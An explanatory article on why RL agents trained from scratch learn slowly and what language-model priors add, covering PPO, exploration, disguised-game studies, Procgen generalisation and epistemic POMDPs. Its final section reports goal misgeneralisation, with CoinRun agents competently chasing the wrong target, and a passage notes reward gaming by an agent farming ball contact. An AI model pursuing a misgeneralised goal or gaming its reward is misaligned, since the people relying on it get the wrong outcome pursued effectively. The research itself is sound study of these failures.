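# Why reinforcement-learning agents trained from scratch struggle with complex tasks, and what language models add

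## How reinforcement learning works, and what its critics say it lacks

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent tries an action, receives a numerical reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. RL has produced champion-level Go programs, programs that play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, and controllers for simulated and real robots. In the purest form of RL, a standalone agent learns its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, entirely in its task's own environment, without human demonstrations or pretraining on other data.

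Critics object that RL agents start with no prior knowledge. Since 2022, researchers have proposed large language models as the remedy. These neural networks learn to predict text from an enormous body of writing, which gives them a good deal of information about doors, keys, ladders and recipes.

### The learning loop

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to RL, covers most of the basic vocabulary. At every step the environment is in some state, which is a complete description of the situation. The agent receives an observation, which may leave out part of the state (a robot's camera does not see behind a wall). The agent picks an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward. An episode is one complete attempt, from the start to success, failure or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and training aims for a policy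 with the highest possible expected return.

Later rewards usually count for less. The discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a column of three squares and an exit at each end, where only the bottom exit pays a reward of 1. With γ at 0, only the final step into that exit has any value. With γ at 1, moving up from the middle square is worth as much as moving down, because the agent can turn round and collect the same reward later. With γ at 0.9, the discount makes the shorter route better, since going straight down from the middle is worth 0.9, while stepping up first and then coming back is worth 0.9³, or 0.729.

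Those numbers are values. A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a particular policy from there on. The advantage of an action is the expected return from taking it and then following the policy, minus the value of the state. Under the best policy, the middle square has a value of 0.9 and stepping up has an expected return of 0.729, so stepping up has an advantage of −0.171.

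Policy-gradient methods use advantages to change the agent's behaviour. The policy is a neural network with weights θ that outputs a probability for each action. After a batch of play, the algorithm moves the weights along the average of ∇log π(a|s) × Â. The gradient term is the direction that increases the probability of action a in state s, and the estimated advantage Â sets the sign and size of the move. Actions become more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse.

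It is hard to choose how far to move the policy, because several large updates on the same batch can wreck one that was working. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed a fix that made its method, PPO, a standard choice. PPO tracks the ratio r between an action's new probability and its old one. It maximises an objective equal to the smaller of r × Â and the same product with r clipped to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the old policy jumped with probability 0.25 and the jump went well. Raising that probability to 0.30 improves the objective, but raising it further on the same batch adds nothing. If the jump went badly, lowering the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.20. Because PPO uses the smaller quantity, a change in the wrong direction still lowers the objective by the full amount. Copies of the agent then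 collect fresh data with the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

Clipping made a large difference when Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks. They trained agents for a million steps on each task and scaled the scores so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the updates. The second average was negative because training left the robot performing far worse than random on one task.

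PPO does not represent what an action means. "Jump" is one of the network's outputs, and the algorithm would run identically if someone shuffled the labels. This lets the same few lines of code train both a walking robot and an Atari player, but it also means that both start with no information about what legs or ladders are for.

### Where learning from scratch gets expensive

Exploration means trying actions that the agent does not yet have good data on. If one slot machine has paid well so far and the one next to it is untested, an agent that always repeats its best result never learns what the second machine pays. Under a common rule called ε-greedy, the agent acts at random a small fraction of the time. This rule is crude because it ignores how far apart the agent's estimates are. In Murphy's example, with two actions and a 10% rate of random choice, the agent takes the worse-looking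 action 5% of the time whether the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9.

Credit assignment means working out which actions led to the reward. An agent playing chess may lose on move 60 because of a careless pawn push on move 12. That one loss counts against all sixty moves, including the good ones, so the agent has to average results over many games to separate the blunder from the rest.

An agent is more sample-efficient if it needs less interaction with its environment to reach a given level of skill. A simulator can run a million steps quickly, but a physical robot taking one action per second would need about eleven and a half days of uninterrupted practice, for one task. An agent can reduce the interaction it needs by learning a world model, which predicts what its actions will cause, and doing part of its practice inside that model.

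Agents can also fail to generalise. An agent trained in a single maze can succeed by memorising the sequence of turns, which won't help it in a similar maze with a different layout. The generalisation gap is the drop in performance between the situations an agent trained on and new ones of the same kind.

### A lock with a million combinations

A combination lock illustrates the exploration problem. In each episode, the agent takes ten steps, choosing one of four actions at each. Only one sequence opens the lock and earns a reward of 1; the rest earn 0, and the agent gets no feedback along the way about which actions were right. This reward is called sparse because it arrives only after a long run of correct actions. As a result, the agent learns almost nothing from early trials.

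An agent choosing at random opens the lock with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or one in 1,048,576. An event of probability p takes 1/p trials on average, so the first success takes about a million episodes. PPO doesn't shorten this wait, because until the lock opens once, every return is 0, every action turns out exactly as well as expected, and the gradient doesn't make any action more likely.

Prior knowledge, meaning whatever an agent knows about a task before its first action in it, changes the arithmetic drastically:

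| Probability of the right action at each step | Average episodes to the first success |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 0.25 (random choice) | 1,048,576 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 |
| 0.9 | about 3 |
| 0 at any single step | never |

A prior that is right only half the time at each step cuts the average wait for a success by a factor of a thousand. But the probabilities multiply, so one step where the prior is badly wrong can make the wait much longer. If all ten steps have a probability of 0.9, the average wait is about 3 episodes, and lowering one of them to 0.01 raises it to about 258. If one step has a probability of exactly zero, no amount of practice helps, because the agent never tries the action it needs. A little random exploration fixes this. If the agent ignores its prior a tenth of the time and picks at random, the probability at that step rises from zero to 0.025, and the average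 wait is about 203 episodes.

A better reward would also help. If the lock clicked after each correct action, an agent that remembered the clicks and never repeated a mistake would need about 16 episodes, even without a prior.

Real tasks are mostly easier than the lock because many sequences of actions will work, though in the survival game Crafter random play almost never earns the later rewards. The more important difference here is that people write down advice that helps with real tasks, such as "Find the key before you try the door," while the lock's code is arbitrary and no amount of reading would reveal it. A language model should help more with a task the more that task depends on knowledge people write down.

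### The claim under test

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case against learning from scratch in *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents*, first released in 2023 and later revised. They write that earlier agents acted on "simple and heuristic policy functions" and learned in "isolated and restricted environments", which is very unlike how people learn. They argue that agents built on language models have broader knowledge of the world and can act sensibly even without training on domain-specific data.

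Wang and colleagues assert this without running an experiment to test it. The works they cite for the older approach include the PPO paper and the paper on deep Q-learning for Atari games, both of which report agents getting good at their tasks. "Heuristic" is also an odd word for these policies, since a heuristic is a rule of thumb that somebody writes and these policies were learned. The "isolated" criticism is stronger, because a standalone agent does get all its data from one environment.

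The argument combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that standalone agents fail because they lack knowledge, and the second is that language models supply it. An agent might instead fail because it lacks memory or fine motor control, and then text would not help much. The phrase about acting without domain training is also ambiguous, because a language model that has read a hundred walkthroughs of a game has trained on that domain, though not by playing.

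*Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) makes a more careful version of the argument. Classical RL starts from a random policy and explores many worthless states. A pretrained language model starts from an informed policy, which RL then refines, a process the paper calls prior-guided exploration. On this view, language models are a starting point for RL rather than a replacement. The paper supports the argument with a formula but no measurements.

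Surveys sympathetic to language-model agents also list their weaknesses. In *A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents*, Liu, Bai and colleagues repeat the complaint about older agents, but add that language-model agents struggle to learn from trial and error as quickly as people do. Wang and colleagues point to hallucination, in which language models produce false information with high confidence. In the lock example, this would mean starting with a prior probability close to zero on the right action.

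### What self-taught systems have done

The obvious counterexample is AlphaZero, a system from Google's laboratory DeepMind that learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that it became stronger than the leading programs in all three games, using one architecture. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and its opponent Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero's learned judgement of positions made up for a gap of nearly 900 to 1. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo first learned from databases of human games because researchers had never found heuristics that played Go well. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned through self-play instead.

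So mastering a hard task does not always require human knowledge. But board games suit reinforcement learning unusually well. Simulating a game takes very little computation, the rules never change and are known exactly to the program, and the result is always clear. Self-play also avoids the problem of rare rewards. Two equally weak players still produce a winner in many of their games, so the learner gets rewards from the start, and its opponent improves at the same pace as it does. A household robot has none of these advantages. AlphaZero's method works for different games, but each game needed its own training, and a network that has mastered chess cannot play Go.

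Some researchers think this approach can go much further. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, has argued that RL is the only route to AI that surpasses human knowledge, as Fortune (2026) reported when he left DeepMind to found a start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. By September the company was valued at $5 billion and planned to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. The plan may not work, and the valuation is weak evidence that it will. But the worry behind it is reasonable, because text records what people already know, and an agent that relies on it may never try what nobody has written about.

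### Where a language model can fit

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces more text. To let it act, programmers wrap it in software called a harness, which supplies observations, tools, memory and ways to act. For example, the harness might describe a room with a locked chest and a brass key, then prompt the model for the next move. The model writes a line or two of reasoning and then a command to take the key. The harness carries out the command, adds the result to the record, and prompts the model again. A language-model agent is the model and harness together, repeating this loop until the task ends. Wang and colleagues divide the agent into a profile that sets its role, a memory, a planning module and an action module. Liu and colleagues also include perception and feedback.

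The model's weights stay fixed in agents of this type, so anything the agent learns during a task exists only as text in its record. But RL can train the language model itself, so the two approaches can be combined. Acting is also slow because each action depends on the whole history so far. By Murphy's account, the computing time for an episode therefore grows with the square of its length. The PPO robots, by comparison, ran on networks with two layers of 64 units.

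A language model can serve as the policy or play other roles. Most of these other roles produce a hybrid, in which the language model and RL each do part of the work.

| Role | What the language model produces | What does the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing among skills | A score for each skill the agent has | Separately trained policies carry out the skill |
| Proposing goals | Targets to attempt, in words | RL learns how to reach them |
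| Writing rewards | Code or judgements that score behaviour | RL learns a policy from the scores |
| Writing programs | Code for a policy or a world model | The code runs by itself, or a planner searches with it |
| Being the policy | The next action, at every step | The harness carries it out |

Choosing among skills requires connecting words and plans to what is present and possible in the agent's surroundings, a problem called grounding. A language model may output "fetch a sponge", a reasonable step in general, when the kitchen has no sponge. The robotics system SayCan addresses this by weighting the model's score for each skill by a learned estimate of whether the skill would succeed in the current situation.

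An older way to encourage exploration is to give the agent a bonus for novelty. Murphy describes how this can go wrong. An agent rewarded for unpredictable observations may stay in front of a television showing static, because static never becomes predictable. A language model can instead suggest goals that are new and that a person might also find useful.

Written rewards give an agent feedback before it completes a task, but they can also teach it the wrong behavior. If a football-playing agent earns a bonus for contact with the ball, it may learn to touch the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win the match. In the simplest cases, a bonus provably leaves the best policy unchanged if it is the change in a score for the situation from one step to the next, with the discount applied. The rewards a language model writes don't necessarily take that form.

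An agent that uses programs doesn't have to call the language model at every step, and the programs can be checked. In WorldCoder, one of Murphy's examples, a language model writes code that predicts what the environment will do. The agent plans with the code and then acts. False beliefs about the world appear as bugs in the code, which the language model repairs when the agent sends back failed predictions.

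How much damage a language model's mistakes can do depends on its role. A poor goal wastes some practice, and a suggested reward can be found unhelpful during RL if someone measures success on the real task. When the model is the policy, its mistakes directly affect what the agent does. There is some evidence that the same model is also more useful in the indirect roles. In Motif, a language model compares pairs of situations and an agent is trained by RL on its preferences. Murphy reports that in follow-up work, the model was more useful as a source of reward than for choosing actions directly.

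## A platform game with its familiar objects disguised

Nobody can give an RL agent everything a person knows and see how much it improves, so it is hard to test directly whether agents learn slowly because they lack knowledge. It is easier to keep people from using what they know. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* by changing how a game looked but not how it worked.

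The study started with a small platform game in which a robot has to reach a princess, using bricks and ladders and avoiding fire. Players got no instructions. Forty people finished it in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 action inputs. Another forty played the same game with unfamiliar textures in place of the pictures and needed about 2 minutes and 6,500 inputs. An RL agent took about 4 million actions to solve each version.

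The main experiment used a larger game that resembles Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that was notoriously hard for RL agents. The player has to collect a key and then reach a door, and the only reward comes at the end. Touching a pink slime, landing on spikes or falling off the lowest platform restarts the game. For each version, Dubey and colleagues recruited 120 new players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They paid each player $1 for finishing the game and set a time limit of 30 minutes.

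### What each disguise cost

| Version of the game | Minutes | Deaths | States visited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need alternating left and right key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects with misleading looks | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
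| Textured space, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the visual clues about objects removed at once | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

In the version with misleading looks, the slime and the spikes looked like coins and ice cream, the ladders looked like fire, and the key and door looked like spikes and enemies. People took longer on it than on the plain blocks, so misleading looks slowed them more than uninformative ones. Another version rotated the screen by 90 degrees, so that things fell sideways, and another reversed the arrow keys. Each change raised the average time to about 3 minutes.

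Players seem to have used the pictures partly to work out what to do next. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did in the version with plain blocks.

With all the visual clues gone, people moved around almost at random. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay to $2.25. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty, because some players dropped out and there was a time limit.

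From these results they ranked the kinds of prior knowledge. The idea that distinct objects are worth exploring ranked first, followed by the expectation that things that look alike behave alike. Knowing what particular objects are and which surfaces allow standing or climbing ranked lower, and knowing how to operate an object ranked last. Infants acquire these kinds of knowledge in roughly the same order.

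The ranking is less certain than the individual results, because some versions combined disguises. The decoy version kept the plain blocks, so its 7.7 minutes include the time lost to not recognising the objects. The version with dissimilar platforms kept the textured background. Taken separately, decoys added 3.4 minutes, dissimilar platforms 2.9, textures 2.9 and plain blocks 2.5. These figures are close enough that the order could easily change in another game.

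### Why an agent has little to lose

The visual disguises didn't change the game's structure, so a player with no expectations about keys or ladders should have found every version about equally hard. People took up to eleven times as long on the disguised versions, so their expectations must have been saving them time in the original. A standalone agent has no such expectations, so a disguise shouldn't slow it down.

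Another possible explanation is that the new pictures are simply harder to make out. Dubey and colleagues checked this by training an RL agent on disguised versions of the small game, since the large one was too hard for it. They used an agent with a novelty bonus because A3C, a standard method of the time, had not come close to solving even the small game after 10 million steps.

This agent needed about as many actions with plain blocks, decoys or textured backgrounds as in the original game. It needed nearly twice as many when the platforms and ladders all looked different from one another. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole screen and so tends to treat similar-looking things alike. The agent therefore started with one useful assumption, which came from the network's design rather than from experience.

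The check has some weaknesses. The results average five successful training runs per version, so they leave out failures and could miss a moderate difference. Clutter may also hinder the human eye more than it hinders a neural network. The plain blocks best address that concern, because they add no clutter and still more than doubled the time.

More seriously, knowledge of objects accounts for only part of the gap between people and the agent. In the small game, the agent needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people did. Disguising the objects cut that ratio to about 600. If people had slowed down elevenfold in the small game, as they did in the large game without any visual clues, they would have needed about 33,000 actions, and the agent would still have needed 120 times as many.

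Some of the remaining gap probably comes from knowledge that the disguises didn't remove. Players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves left and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues built a version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, and they struggled to finish it themselves despite hundreds of plays of an earlier version. But part of the gap may come from how fast people learn. A person who lands on a spike once will usually avoid the next one, while an RL agent may need many deaths to learn the same thing. The figure of 4 million actions also comes from one 2017 algorithm, and a better one might need far fewer without any prior knowledge of ladders.

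The experiment is strong evidence that prior knowledge makes people quick at this game, but weaker evidence that RL agents are slow because they lack it. It also used only one game, full of things people already know about, and disguising an abstract puzzle would take away less of their knowledge.

### Disguising a game from a language model

In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to a hybrid of an RL agent and a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. The agent stores its past experience and learns from it repeatedly. The vision-language model scores clips of that experience for signs of meaningful progress, and the agent revisits the high-scoring clips more often. Across grid puzzles and simulated robot tasks, this raised average success rates by 15 to 57% over earlier ways of choosing what to revisit.

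They then disguised the objects only in the clips sent to the vision-language model, leaving the task and the agent's own observations unchanged. Swapping the objects' pictures slowed learning, and when noise patterns replaced the objects, the agent did no better than one using a standard method with no language model. This is a cleaner test than the one with people because only the model giving advice loses the use of its knowledge.

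When a language model plays a game by itself, researchers can disguise the game by rewording it. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, reworded tic-tac-toe this way. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game because the numbers fit into a three-by-three square whose rows, columns and diagonals all sum to 15. Another version adds 5 to every number, and a third turns the sum into a story about crossing a river in three jumps. The table compares the story with the ordinary game. Tokens are the chunks of text a model produces, including its reasoning.

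| Model | Optimal moves, ordinary game | Optimal moves, river story | Tokens per move, ordinary game | Tokens per move, river story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 876 | 2,172 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 99.1% | 807 | 3,588 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 95.9% | 3,772 | 13,868 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 72.1% | 2,471 | 4,923 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 70.3% | 2,245 | 8,825 |

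The three strongest models played as well as before but needed roughly two and a half to four and a half times as much text per move. Two weaker models did about 25 percentage points worse.

The strongest models may have recognized the game despite the disguise. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned tic-tac-toe in its reasoning in 98% of cases in the river story, so it could use whatever its training data contained about the game. (Games written to be new to the player, such as ARC-AGI-3, avoid this problem.) Recognition isn't necessary to play well, though. When 5 was added to every number, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game only 26% of the time but still chose an optimal move 99% of the time.

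Renaming did more damage in a harder task. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave models the complete rules of 35 games, including chess and checkers, in a formal logic language. The models had to work out the exact position after five moves, which takes no strategy. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73% right with the original names, 64% with random strings, 58% with numbered placeholders and 52% with unrelated dictionary words. GPT-OSS 120B fell from 39% to about 8% with strings or placeholders and to 1% with dictionary words. The names should not have mattered, because the rules contained everything the models needed. Dictionary words did the most harm, which is consistent with the effect of the misleading pictures in the platform game.

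Stronger models lose less performance in both experiments. It is harder to tell whether newer models do too, because the newer ones played tic-tac-toe, a far easier game.

A drop in performance after renaming also doesn't measure only lost knowledge, since some labels are harder to keep track of. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) compared labels for a door-opening puzzle. Claude Opus solved 26 of 40 episodes when the labels were single letters, and fewer when they were nonsense words or random strings.

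Familiar names help only if the game works as they suggest. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games with arbitrary rules, a large creature may require a small weapon. Qwen3.5-27B did no better with real names than with nonsense syllables, and on one family of tasks it did slightly better with the nonsense syllables. Prior knowledge can also raise a model's score without making it better at the game. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested models on the courtroom game Ace Attorney and found that those that reproduced fans' transcripts more accurately tended to score higher. This correlation disappeared after the researchers masked names, paraphrased the text and prompted the models to reason.

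### When the rules change

Changing a game's rules makes prior knowledge false, rather than just hiding it as renaming does. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) altered the survival game Crafter so that, for example, mining stone might yield diamonds and cows might attack. The paper compared a simple GPT-4 agent with DreamerV3, an RL agent that learns a world model and which trained from scratch in each world for a million steps. The scores combine success rates on 22 achievements.

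| World | GPT-4 agent | DreamerV3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal rules | 8.0% | 14.2% |
| Changed terrain | 7.6% | 13.0% |
| Changed survival and crafting rules | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| All three changed | 1.0% | 4.0% |

When Tang and colleagues changed the survival and crafting rules, the GPT-4 agent lost most of its score and DreamerV3 lost nothing. Writing the true rules into the prompt raised the GPT-4 agent's score to 9.2%, so most of the loss came from not knowing the new rules. With all three changes, however, DreamerV3 did badly too, so that world must be harder to learn even for an agent with no prior expectations. The disguised platform games mostly avoid this complication.

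Newer models still have this problem. *OntoAct* (2026) tested newer models on the same seven altered worlds and found that more capable ones scored higher, but that combined changes remained difficult. *SciGame* (2026), which tests models as recent as GPT-5.6 on discovering scientific laws, reports that prior knowledge hindered them when the laws differed from the real ones. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) found that agents can learn more slowly when the objects change between episodes, even if the rules stay fixed.

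One remedy is to make the agent test its beliefs. In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built an agent that hypothesizes a new rule when an outcome contradicts its prediction. It acts on the rule only after further independent evidence supports it, and narrows or drops the rule if it finds counterexamples. The agent recovered in a grid world whose rules changed without notice.

People make the same kind of mistake. In another game, Dubey and colleagues showed players a robot and a princess and hid extra rewards in the empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

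As with the combination lock, practice can correct a wrong expectation only if the agent sometimes acts against it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million simulated games, so they knew what the models had seen. In these games a key usually opens a chest, but some locks have changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. The key also fails one time in five on an ordinary lock, so a single failure is weak evidence that the lock has changed. If 5% of locks have changed, then after k failures the probability that this lock is one of them is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ), which is 21% after one failure and 57% after two.

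Before RL, the models switched to the hammer about that often. After RL, they switched less often after one failure (10%) and more often after two (77%), which earns more reward. But when the training games showed the switch after two failures in at most 1 in 232 decisions, none of 90 RL runs learned it, and RL cut the small remaining probability of trying the hammer by a quarter to a half. At 1 in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch when given four to eight times as much practice. An agent choosing between the two tools at random would have tried the hammer half the time. What the models had learned about keys reduced the practice they needed on ordinary chests but made the changed chests much harder to learn.

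## CoinRun: new levels of a game already mastered

RL researchers usually tested agents on the levels used for training, so their tests could not show the generalisation gap, which appears only on new levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game designed to measure the gap. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the right end. Hitting an obstacle ends the episode, and the coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can make billions of levels and keep some back for testing.

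They trained PPO agents for 256 million steps each, on sets ranging from 100 levels to an unlimited number. They also compared two networks for processing the screen, a small one with three convolutional layers and a deeper one called IMPALA. The table gives the share of levels in which the agents got the coin.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
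| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

After training on 100 levels, the agents solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. Reducing this gap to two percentage points took about 4,000 training levels with the deeper network and 16,000 with the small one. With only 100 training levels, the deeper network did no better on new levels than the small one, so a better network learned more from varied levels but couldn't make up for a lack of them.

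The gap was harder to close in a maze game where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. Shrinking the difference to one percentage point took about 64,000 training mazes.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried regularisation, which makes it harder for a network to memorise. They penalised large weights, randomly switched off parts of the network (dropout), and rescaled the signals inside it (batch normalisation). They also tried data augmentation, covering random patches of the screen with coloured rectangles. With 500 training levels, each technique improved the score on new levels, though dropout helped less than the weight penalty. Combining three of them was only slightly better than using one, which suggests that they address much the same weakness. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped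 most, although those agents also trained for twice as long.

### Sixteen games and a missing comparison

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games built on the same principle, with CoinRun as the first. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. Larger networks again learned faster and generalised better.

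In many of the games, adding levels eventually raised the score on the training levels too. This is surprising because a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think the easier levels teach skills that the agent uses on the harder ones.

They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, sending them back to the first level after each failure. The agents became competent on the early levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general. Atari games have a roughly similar fixed structure, so a high Atari score may partly reflect a memorised route.

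Even a score on new levels can mislead without a comparison to random play. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, made that comparison for eight of the games. In the maze game Heist, agents trained on 200 levels finished 69% of those levels and 30% of new ones, while random play finished 35% and 32%. On new levels, then, the trained agents did no better than random play. Keshari trained them for the standard 25 million steps, but with some unusual settings, such as unscaled rewards. Those settings are probably not the cause, because the results that Cobbe and colleagues published for the easy version of Heist also end up close to random play.

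### Why a practised agent repeats its mistakes

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that memorising is only part of the problem. Their simplest example is a guessing game in which the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name it. The agent loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right. They trained an agent with deep Q-learning, a standard RL method. On new pictures, it either got the answer at once or repeated the same wrong answer indefinitely.

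Suppose a question has two possible answers and, based on everything the agent has learned, A is 60% likely to be right and B 40%. An agent that always answers A succeeds 60% of the time, however many tries it gets, while one that switches to B after failing always succeeds within two tries. If each wrong answer loses a point and the game stops after 100 tries, the first agent loses 40 points on average and the second loses 0.4.

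The agent eventually learns the right answer to every training picture, so training doesn't teach it to switch answers after a wrong guess. Once its first guess is always correct, it gets no practice at recovering from a wrong one, and an agent that would repeat a wrong guess earns the same training score as one that would switch.

Ghosh and colleagues generalize this. A task is a Markov decision process (MDP) if the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. It is fully observed if the agent can see the whole state, and a partially observable MDP (POMDP) if some of the state is hidden. In the guessing game, the picture determines the answer, so nothing is hidden in the usual sense. But the agent doesn't know which rule connects pictures to answers, because several rules fit what it saw in training.

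They call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" because the hidden part is something the agent doesn't know). Let D be the agent's training data and P(M|D) the probability, given that data, that M is the true environment. Each episode begins by drawing one M from this distribution. The agent plays in M until the episode ends, seeing the states as usual but never which M it is in. The value of a policy π is its average return over these environments:

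J(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M|D).

If the probabilities assigned before training were right, this is also the return to expect from the policy on new levels.

The best policy for this problem usually needs memory, because a failed attempt is evidence about which environment the agent is in. Without memory, the best policy is usually random. In the example with two answers, this random policy picks A about 55% of the time and makes about one mistake on average.

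The best policy may even consist of actions that are second-best in every environment. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, or it can look through the windows of the enclosures, a method that works 95% of the time. Training favours the map, because the robot can learn to read the map of every training zoo perfectly. But if it would misread one in five maps of new zoos, it should look through the windows.

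On this account, prior knowledge could also replace some practice. P(M|D) depends on the agent's assumptions before training as well as on the data, so an agent that starts with good assumptions needs fewer levels to rule out the remaining possibilities.

The experimental support is moderate. Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of 200 Procgen levels and penalised each for straying from a combined policy that allows any action at least one of them favours. This method, LEEP, beat PPO on new levels in three of four games and tied in the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below its starting level, and LEEP avoided this. But LEEP's policy has no memory, so it cannot rule out actions that have already failed, and four policies only crudely represent all the environments that fit the data.

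Keshari's results also partly fit the theory. In the game Miner, the trained policies scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled actions from their learned probabilities. They scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, below the 1.17 from random play. A policy with no randomness can get stuck repeating a failing move, though Keshari did not establish that this was the cause. In two other games, always taking the most probable action worked better.

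### The moved coin

In the tests so far, the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) changed the generator in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on ordinary CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested them with the coin in a random place they could reach. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

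On new levels, these agents still avoided obstacles well but used that skill to get to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, as distinct from a failure to carry over skill, in which an agent would keep hitting obstacles. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous because an incompetent agent mostly causes accidents, while a competent one can pursue the wrong goal effectively.

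Training on more levels of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, trained an agent on 100,000 levels, far more than are needed to close the ordinary gap between performance on training levels and on new ones. The agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, so it probably picked up most of those coins in passing.

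Langosco and colleagues also checked what the agent had learned to do instead. When they made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. But the part of the network that estimates value had learned to give its highest estimates near the wall, whether or not there was a coin.

Training had given the agent no reason to prefer the coin, since "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every level. A person would probably guess correctly, because coins in games are usually for collecting. Dubey and colleagues made this kind of knowledge harder to use by disguising the objects in their platform game. Other cases have no obvious right answer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though its training hadn't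 settled whether colour or shape mattered.

Varying the training levels can help a great deal, but the designer has to know what to vary. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the corner of a maze, the agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area during training.

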